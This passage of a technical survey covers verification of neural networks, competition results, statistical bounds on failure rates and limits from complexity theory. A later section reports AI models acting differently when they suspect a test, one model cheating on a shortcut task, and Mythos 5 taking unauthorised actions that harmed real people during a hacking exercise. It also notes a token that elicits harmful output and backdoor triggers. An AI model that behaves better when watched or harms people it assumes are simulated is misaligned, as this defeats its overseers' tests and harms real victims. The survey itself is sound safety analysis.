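over the same range of x. Its true minimum is 0, but the best bound available from straight lines is −0.5, so they cannot prove that y ≥ −0.1. Branch and bound combines lines with splitting. For x below 0, both units output zero and y = 0. For x above 0, ReLU(x) is simply x, and the line above ReLU(x − 0.5) tightens to x/2, so y ≥ x − 2(x/2) = 0. The proof is complete after one split, although the sign of x − 0.5 is still undecided in the second case.

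A ReLU unit is undecided when the bounds on its input allow both positive and negative values. Each split on such a unit doubles the number of cases, so n undecided units can mean 2ⁿ cases. Thirty undecided units give about a billion cases, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ if the bounds decided none of them. The method is practical because the bounds usually decide many units at the start, and each split tightens the bounds on later units, which settles many cases early.

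The number of units that stay undecided depends on the network's weights, not just on the function they compute. One benchmark in the 2026 competition used a tool called ReLUSplitter, which rewrites a network into an equivalent one that has more undecided units and is therefore harder to verify.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations have to hold the weights and the coefficients of all the lines on a single graphics processor. They adapted two techniques from training large models to spread the load over several processors. New types of unit also need their own bounding rules, and a wrong rule would make the verifier unsound. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) presents a way to generate provably sound rules.

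### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, gives the best overview of what these tools can do. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and giving up scores zero. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The 2026 main track had 3,373 questions across 24 benchmarks.

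| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
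| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It settled 94% of the questions in 2026. Its lead needs some discounting, because its own team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck, the runner-up, was a newcomer. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it gave no incorrect answers.

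SuperSimple looks for counterexamples with a standard attack, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, and never splits the problem into cases. These simple methods settled 46% of the questions. On ACAS Xu, they proved 54 of the 139 true properties, so most of the proofs there depended on splitting into cases.

The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. For the largest, VGG16, which classifies ImageNet photographs, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the benchmark, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, it proved only 123 of 200 properties. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the people who chose the vision-transformer properties had removed the easy ones. Still, parameter count alone is clearly a poor guide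 to how hard a network's properties are to prove.

Besides resistance to small changes in an image, the properties included monotonicity for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Monotonicity here means that a given shift in the measurements must never move the estimate in the wrong direction. Other properties concerned limits on a power grid or the stability of a small flying robot.

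Verifiers had the least success proving properties on a benchmark of German road signs. Its networks use only weights of plus or minus one, to save energy in a vehicle. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, so no verifier could have proved those.

### Training networks that can be verified

Developers can use certified training to make a network's robustness easier to prove. Unlike ordinary training against attacks, certified training lowers a calculated upper bound on the error over all allowed inputs, usually an interval bound because it takes little compute. The resulting network also tends to be more robust.

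Kaulen trained six networks in this way for the 2026 competition, using a method that combines the error under attack with the interval bound. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. CIFAR-10 has photographs 32 pixels square in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger pictures in 200 categories. The change in the table is the most that an attacker may add to or subtract from each number in the picture.

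| Data and largest change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

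Smoothing cannot certify large photographs against changes anywhere near 8/255 to every number, so 35.49% is a real achievement. But this network classifies only 57.19% of CIFAR-10 images correctly even without an attack, while ordinary training produces networks that exceed 95%. In a system that is seldom attacked, the extra errors could reduce safety more than the certificate improves it.

Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, using almost 35 days of computing without producing an answer. The timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the wide network's certified share is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but if every picture that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. We therefore don't know which network is more robust, and only the certified share counts as a guarantee.

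In one sense, the loss of accuracy is mathematically avoidable. The 2021 textbook describes a theorem that any network has a close approximation whose robustness can be proved with plain intervals. However, the known construction probably produces a network of exponential size, so it isn't a practical way to build one.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is itself a complicated program and part of the trusted base. The competition's counts of incorrect answers roughly indicate how often verifiers fail, although they mix different faults. Agate's 955 incorrect answers came from a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it returned. This bug is harmless to a user, who can run the network and see that the counterexample is false. SobolBox bases some of its claimed proofs on sampled outputs, and its developer describes them as unsound.

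False proofs are the dangerous fault, and the counts may miss many of them because the organisers seldom know the right answer in advance. When one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers accept the counterexample if it is valid and the proof otherwise. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

The SoundnessBench benchmark contains deliberately planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, and its only incorrect answer in the main track was on this benchmark. PyRAT found 7 and CORA found none, so failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence that none exists.

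Rounding is a subtler source of false proofs. Verifiers usually reason as if a network used exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 from that result gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

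This affects even how a competition is judged. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification approximately, so, as Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers calculated the output with one fixed version of one program. If that output violated the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the result did not count against a tool that had proved the property. Results very close to the boundary can still depend on the machine.

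Zombori and colleagues (2021) showed that someone who designs a network's weights can exploit rounding to make a verifier certify a false property. A rounding fault that affects one input in a trillion hardly matters for ordinary safety, but an attacker who knows the input can send it every time. A malicious supplier can also design the network to choose where the fault occurs.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding can only loosen the bounds. PyRAT's developers report that their tool is sound against rounding errors on ordinary processors, and it gave no incorrect answers in 2026. Many research results lack this protection. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves its method sound for real numbers, but most of its experiments used standard computer arithmetic.

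### Proofs that a second program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but when a verifier reports that none exists, users have traditionally had to trust it. Proof-producing verifiers record their reasoning so that a much simpler program can check this result too. Isac and colleagues (2022) helped introduce the approach for neural networks, and NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own method.

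For the two-unit network above, a very short record could list the split at x = 0 and give a calculation for each side showing that no counterexample exists there. On the side where x is at least 0, a counterexample would need 1 − x < −0.5, so x > 1.5, which contradicts x ≤ 1. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that each calculation is correct, regardless of how the verifier chose its splits or lines. If the checker uses exact fractions, rounding inside the verifier no longer matters either.

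Checking a proof reduces what must be trusted but does not eliminate it. The checker must be correct, and the deployed network still rounds its calculations. Everyone must also interpret the specification the same way. Until this year, each team wrote its own program to read the competition's specification language, and the programs differed slightly in what they accepted. A new version of the language has a formal grammar and standard software for reading it. Proofs can also be enormous, because they must record every case the verifier had to consider.

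Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal, so the competition does not require them yet. Doing the whole verification inside a proof assistant, a program that checks general mathematical proofs, is harder still. Daggitt (2026) points out in lecture slides that writing down a network can crash a proof assistant, since even small networks have tens of millions of parameters. According to the Topos Institute's slides, a network also has no meaningful parts to reason about separately. Someone proving a property of ordinary software can work on one function at a time, but no group of weights has a specified purpose.

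### Transformers and language models

Language models are almost all transformers, a type of network that is still much harder to verify than simpler ones, as Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note. Much of the difficulty comes from attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The network calculates a score for each of K tokens, and a function called softmax turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into positive weights that add up to 1:

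a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)).

The output is an average of the tokens' values with these weights. Changing one score changes every weight, so a verifier that bounds each weight separately loses information. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, the ranges allow the second weight to equal the first. But the weights sum to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3. The first token therefore always gets the most attention.

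Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found the exact lowest average that scores within given ranges can produce. In the worst case, the tokens with the lowest values have their highest possible scores, and all other tokens have their lowest. Once the tokens are sorted by value, the only unknown is where to divide the two groups, so 16 tokens require checking 17 combinations instead of 65,536.

The improvement was large on a very easy task, telling handwritten zeros from ones. For small attention models and changes of up to 0.03 in each pixel, the method raised the certified share of correctly classified pictures from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. In a test on artificial data, the method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. No method can do better from separate ranges for the scores,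 so the remaining looseness comes from the ranges, which ignore that all the scores depend on the same input, just as intervals did in the two-unit example.

The competition's vision transformers had two or three layers and three attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel), and classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The properties allowed each number in a picture to change by up to 1/255. ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This would be a remarkable advance if correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed pictures for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining questions may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks and came tenth overall. Proofs that an independent program could check would settle whether its results here are correct.

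Zhang and colleagues report certificates for the largest model so far, GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Some certificates cover the next token the model predicts, and others cover its internal workings, such as which token an attention head attends to most. Earlier researchers had concluded that two heads in the first layer both detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested these heads on 60 sentences, allowing changes of up to 0.0005 in the model's numerical representation of each token. They certified that one head would still attend most to the same token in every sentence, but could certify this for the other head in only 1.7% of sentences.

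These results cover changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model, so they are weaker guarantees about language than they may sound. On a smaller model, Zhang and colleagues found that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so a certificate of that size covers no text except the original.

The calculation for many layers also depends on an estimate. The method treats the layers as approximately linear, so it has to bound the resulting error. Zhang and colleagues estimate this error from samples, then multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They describe all their results as sound, and their searches found no counterexamples, but sampling can't prove that the error stays within this limit. They have a rigorous bound they could use instead, but in a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times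 larger than the estimate. Certificates for the first layer alone don't need such an estimate.

In September 2026, NeuralSAT's developers published ZonoGPT, which they present as a step towards verifying large GPT models. Even if such work removes the limit on size, researchers must still decide what to prove. A specification might cover every text up to a certain length, but 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10⁹⁰ texts. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier that checks only a model's answers would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A verifier that uses the weights can cover many texts at once, but only if a compact rule describes them. Their method approximately translates a one-layer transformer into a simpler machine and uses a statistical test to compare a model with such a machine.

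Another approach is to describe a set of texts through their embeddings. A competition benchmark called safeNLP does this for medical questions and questions about whether a chatbot is human. Its designers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. Verification tools then tried to prove that a tiny classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the large model that produces the embeddings.

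For ACAS Xu, the precondition and postcondition were short because distances, angles and turns were already defined numerically. Nobody has a comparable formula for requests or answers that would help a poisoner. An answer also consists of many tokens, and each becomes part of the input for the next, so a certificate for one token covers only the first step.

Corsi and colleagues avoid both problems by verifying only a small part of a robot. A large model interprets camera images and instructions, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a safety module with two layers of 32 units. The module also receives measurements such as the distance to nearby obstacles, and it alone chooses the final action. The property to verify is that the module never chooses an unsafe action in a given physical situation, whatever numbers the large model sends. If verified, this property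 holds even when the large model hallucinates.

Verification divides the module's possible inputs into a region certified as safe and a remainder. In the remainder, a separate program checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. In the experiments, the combined system committed no safety violations. The approach depends on accurate sensors and on being able to describe the danger with a few measurements, so it suits a robot near a wall better than an agent writing an email. The certificates also guarantee only that, with high probability, at most a small share of the certified region is unsafe. An adversary who can arrange the robot's surroundings might be able to steer it into that unsafe share repeatedly.

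## Statistical bounds on how often a model fails

When a network is too large for a verifier, researchers can run it many times, count the failures, and calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate. They do not need access to the weights, and the calculation does not depend on the network's size. This guarantee covers the average case, and it comes with a confidence level because the sample might contain unusually few failures.

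Suppose that a system fails with probability p on an input drawn from the distribution D, and that testers draw n inputs independently. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. They want to rule out every value of p that would make a clean run surprising, say an event with a probability below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the bound:

If n independent trials produce no failure, then p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence.

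For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand clean trials therefore give a limit of about 3 in 10,000. Randomized smoothing uses the same formula, with votes for a label in place of clean trials.

The 95% describes the testing procedure. If p were above the limit, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. This is not the same as a 95% probability that p is below the limit, which would also depend on prior beliefs about the system. As with smoothing, a large gain in confidence raises the limit only modestly, to 6.9/n at 99.9%. Halving the limit at the same confidence takes twice as many trials.

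If some trials fail, testers can find an upper limit on p with a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The limit is the largest p at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would still have a probability of at least 5%. One failure in 10,000 trials raises the limit from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000. The method can also give a lower limit, which is the smallest p at which the observed number of failures, or more, would have a probability of at least 5%.

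Testers can invalidate the bound by choosing which results to report. If twenty versions of a model each fail at a rate of 3 in 10,000, each has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 trials without a failure, and the chance that at least one does is 64%. Missed failures also weaken the bound. If a judge misses 40% of failures, the test bounds only the rate of those the judge would catch, so the upper limit on all failures rises from 3 to 5 in 10,000.

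### The cost of ruling out rare failures

A chatbot that answers a billion requests a day could meet a limit of 3 failures in 10,000 requests and still fail 300,000 times a day. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be far rarer, about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. With a thousand copies running continuously, it would take 342 years.

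Butler and Finelli (1993) set out this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and also rejected two shortcuts. Extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs still takes far too much testing to reach such rates. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three programs for the same task. If each program fails once in a thousand hours, all three should fail together once in a billion hours, but only if they fail independently. Separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at that level. Independence is also doubtful for neural networks, because an adversarial image made for one network often fools others.

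American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A substantial change to the software would in principle restart the count.

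Short prompts are much cheaper to test than cars or aircraft. A large developer might be able to test a model on three billion of them, but could not run three billion agent tasks that each take a day.

### Searching the tree of possible answers

Before choosing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Anyone with access to these probabilities can work out exactly how likely a given response is, even one too rare to turn up in a sample. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses such calculations to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt.

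Nazeri and colleagues treat the possible responses as a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds one token, and the probability of reaching a partial response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A harm classifier labels any partial response as harmful or harmless. The classifier can be a list of forbidden words, another neural network, or a human moderator. If it labels a partial response harmful, it must label every continuation harmful too, so the search can stop there and count the whole branch as harmful.

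Adding up the probabilities of all harmful branches would give the exact probability of harm, but there are too many branches to check, so the search covers only part of the tree. Suppose a model begins its response with "Sorry" 90% of the time, "Sure" 8% of the time, and something else 2% of the time. After "Sure", it produces a harmful token half of the time. This branch has a probability of 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the total probability of harm is at least 4%, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

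The search can therefore use any heuristic to decide where to look, and the bound will still be valid. Nazeri and colleagues collected 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, averaged the model's internal states for each group, and used the difference between the averages as a direction that points towards harm. The search favours partial responses that are both likely and aligned with this direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less harm and the bound is weaker but still valid.

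In every experiment, the search and ordinary sampling could each generate 1,000 tokens. The figures below are for a search that considers the 20 most likely tokens at each step and a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours the more likely tokens.

| Model and request | Lower bound from search | Limits from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 3.05 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 to 28.4% |
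| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive | 4.08 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 4.31 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ways to rob a bank | 1.76 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 11.9% |

Sampling found no harmful response in any of these cases. Its upper limits are so high because 1,000 tokens only pay for a few dozen responses at most; a limit of 5.2% corresponds to about 70. (These limits come from a two-sided interval, which for zero failures gives about 3.7/n.)

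Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful responses they found that the model "cannot be certified for safety". That follows only if the specification requires the probability of a harmful response to be exactly zero, and a model that gives every token some probability fails that requirement for almost any kind of harm. At a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, someone would have to ask about 33 trillion times to expect one harmful response. The classifier was also crude in most of the experiments. For the Wi-Fi request, it flagged any response that named one of three programs, including a response that warned that such hacking was illegal before naming a general networking tool.

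A low lower bound is not evidence of safety either, because the search can only prove that a model is worse than some standard, not that it is better. For the second row of the table, the results are consistent with any probability of harm between 4 in 10 million and 5%.

The search is more useful for finding out how a model fails. In one experiment it found an odd token, "IAA", that the model rarely chose but that regularly led to harmful responses. Random sampling would almost never have found it. Anyone running an open model on their own computer can make every response start with that token.

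### Upper bounds

An upper bound on harm also requires adding up the probabilities of harmless responses. Suppose that in the example above, a response that starts with "Sorry" ends there 80% of the time. This harmless one-word response has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so at most 28% of the probability can be harmful. The search has found 4% to be harmful and 72% harmless, leaving 24% unresolved.

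In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) built a verifier on this principle that always expands the most likely unfinished response first. They proved that no verifier working one expansion at a time can resolve everything above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. The verifier's bounds are certain, whereas bounds from sampling hold only with a stated confidence.

BEAVER tested five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on two tasks, completing program code and continuing a provocative text, with 300 adversarial prompts for each task. It called a prompt safe if it could prove that the model's probability of producing harmful output was at most 10%, and risky if it could prove that the probability was more than 10%.

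| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The method is much better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe, and its definition of "safe" is loose, allowing one harmful response in ten. With the same budget per prompt, the researchers' own version of Nazeri and colleagues' search found fewer risky prompts and, as expected, could not certify any as safe.

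The responses in these two tasks were at most 32 tokens long, and longer responses are much harder to bound. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, its most likely 32-token response has a probability of about 3%. For 500 tokens, the figure is about 10⁻²³. No search could collect enough complete harmless responses of that length to bring the upper bound on harm much below 100%. The guarantee also covers only one prompt, one set of weights and a temperature of 1.0, and it assumes the harm classifier's labels are correct.

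Some methods reduce the work by exploring only part of the tree of possible outputs. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes LLMCHECKER, which follows only the most likely tokens at each step, for example until they cover 90% of the probability, and calculates exact results for this smaller tree. These results are not upper bounds for the full model. After ten tokens at 90% each, the smaller tree may contain as little as 35% of the full model's probability. If LLMCHECKER then found that biased text had probability zero, outputs with up to 65% of the probability would still be unchecked.

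To cover more than one prompt, researchers go back to sampling. Lumos, a framework from 2025, lets users describe a distribution of prompts in a small programming language, and C3LLM, from the same year, draws whole conversations at random from a graph of related questions. Both then calculate Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals. They can handle long answers and closed models, which BEAVER cannot, but they assume the chosen distribution is the one that matters. Wadhwa and colleagues combined the two approaches by running BEAVER on a random sample of prompts. They found with 95% confidence that, for every model, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a privacy test were risky, meaning the model revealed a leaked email address more than 10% of the time.

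### Forecasting failures that no test has found

Developers want to predict how a model will behave over a billion requests after testing it on a few thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way to do this. For each test prompt, the method estimates the probability that the model responds with an unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so the method uses the largest ones. The maximum rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, and the method extends this trend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. The forecasts worked for sets up to a thousand times larger than the ones tested.

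As Nazeri and colleagues point out, this is a forecast, not a guaranteed bound. It assumes that the trend continues beyond the data. If someone had trained a model to misbehave only when its input contains a secret phrase, the largest probabilities in an ordinary sample would show no sign of it.

In later work, Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare failures occur by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, where harmful responses are common. They weight each harmful response by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe version. If a response has a probability of one in a million in the original and one in ten in the unsafe version, it counts as a hundred-thousandth of a failure. This method takes far fewer samples, but Nazeri and colleagues class its result as an estimate too.

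### When use differs from the test

All bounds from sampled inputs assume that the inputs in real use will follow the same distribution as the inputs in the tests. Suppose that 10,000 trials without a failure have limited the failure rate to 0.03%, but that 1% of real requests are of a kind that the tests never included. The model might fail on all of them, so the limit for real use is about 1.03%, and more tests of the old kind cannot bring it below 1%. The assumption becomes less reliable as models improve, because people give them longer tasks and more tools than the testers had in mind. An attacker deliberately violates it by choosing his own inputs, and repeated attempts raise his chance of finding a failure.

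The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Engineers rarely had to worry about this with a valve or a wing, but a language model can notice signs of a test in its input and respond to them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model in one of its sabotage studies could reliably distinguish test scenarios from records of real use when asked to.

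Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In the worst case, this would make the test much less informative. A model might behave perfectly whenever it suspects a test and otherwise act as it does in real use. If it suspects a test in 96% of 10,000 runs, only 400 runs are informative, and zero failures give an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/400, or 0.75%, instead of 0.03%. If it recognised every test, no number of clean runs would limit its failure rate in use.

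But the 96% does not show that Mythos 5.2 is such a model. A model can consider whether something is a test without concluding that it is, and can do either without changing its behaviour. The figure also comes from a single test. Anthropic looked for a link to behaviour by examining the model's internal states during Anthropic's own audits, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In 43% of transcripts, a judge connected an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

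Experiments have found this effect in different directions. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. For these models, a limit calculated from the tests would probably have been too pessimistic, which is safer than being too optimistic.

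*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the opposite effect in a small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The task was designed to tempt the model to cheat by taking a shortcut. Adding a line that said the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the share only from 57% to 53%. A tester who included the line would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without it by a factor of nearly five. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns a single artificial task. It need not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the line also told the model what was being measured.

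A model can also behave badly because it believes it is in a test. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Even this small sample bounds the failure rate under those conditions between about 10% and 36%, with 95% confidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it attacked were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour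 as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the investigation of this incident, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the difference. More runs of the same test could not settle this, since both explanations predict good results. Records of real use could help, although they show harm only after it has happened. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and production directly.

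## What complexity theory and cryptography rule out

Some limits on guarantees are theorems, so better engineering cannot remove them. Like guarantees, these theorems rest on assumptions, and people often cite them as proof of much broader claims.

### Verifying a network is NP-complete

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some program solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of easy yes-or-no problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for all the others. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

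The standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Checking one setting is easy, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible settings.

A verifier asks whether any allowed input gives a forbidden output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks by turning any 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", the network computes

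y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 0 if all three parts of the clause are false and 1 if at least one is true. The network then adds up the results for all the clauses. The forbidden output is a total equal to the number of clauses, and some input produces it exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast verifier would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Because a network's inputs can be fractions, the construction has to force them to be 0 or 1. Otherwise, setting every input to 0.5 would make y equal to 1 for every clause, even if the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues describe extra units for this purpose, but as printed, those units also accept 0.5. To fix this, the network can compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, and the specification can require the result to be zero. The theorem still holds, and Sälzer and Lange published a corrected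 proof in 2021.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved that verification stays hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification remains hard in the worst case even after a little random noise is added to the weights, so the hardness does not depend on weights having exact values. The proof starts from formulas that either have a solution or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. For a formula with m clauses, the network's highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. This difference grows with m, and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) in every weight is very unlikely to erase it. A verifier that was fast on average over the noise would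 therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-complete problem, which experts also believe to be impossible.

Soltanalian adds that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and neither do NP-completeness results in general. If P ≠ NP, a sound verifier cannot be both complete and fast on every network. But developers can train a network to be easy to verify, so a buyer cannot use NP-completeness to judge how hard a particular network is to verify.

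The theorem explains why some proofs are long. A single input is enough to show that a property fails, but users of a verifier usually want to prove that no such input exists. Unless every "no" answer to an NP problem also has a short proof (NP = coNP), which most experts doubt, no proof system can provide a short proof for every true property of every network.

### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

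If P ≠ NP, 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time, but possibly only slightly more. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

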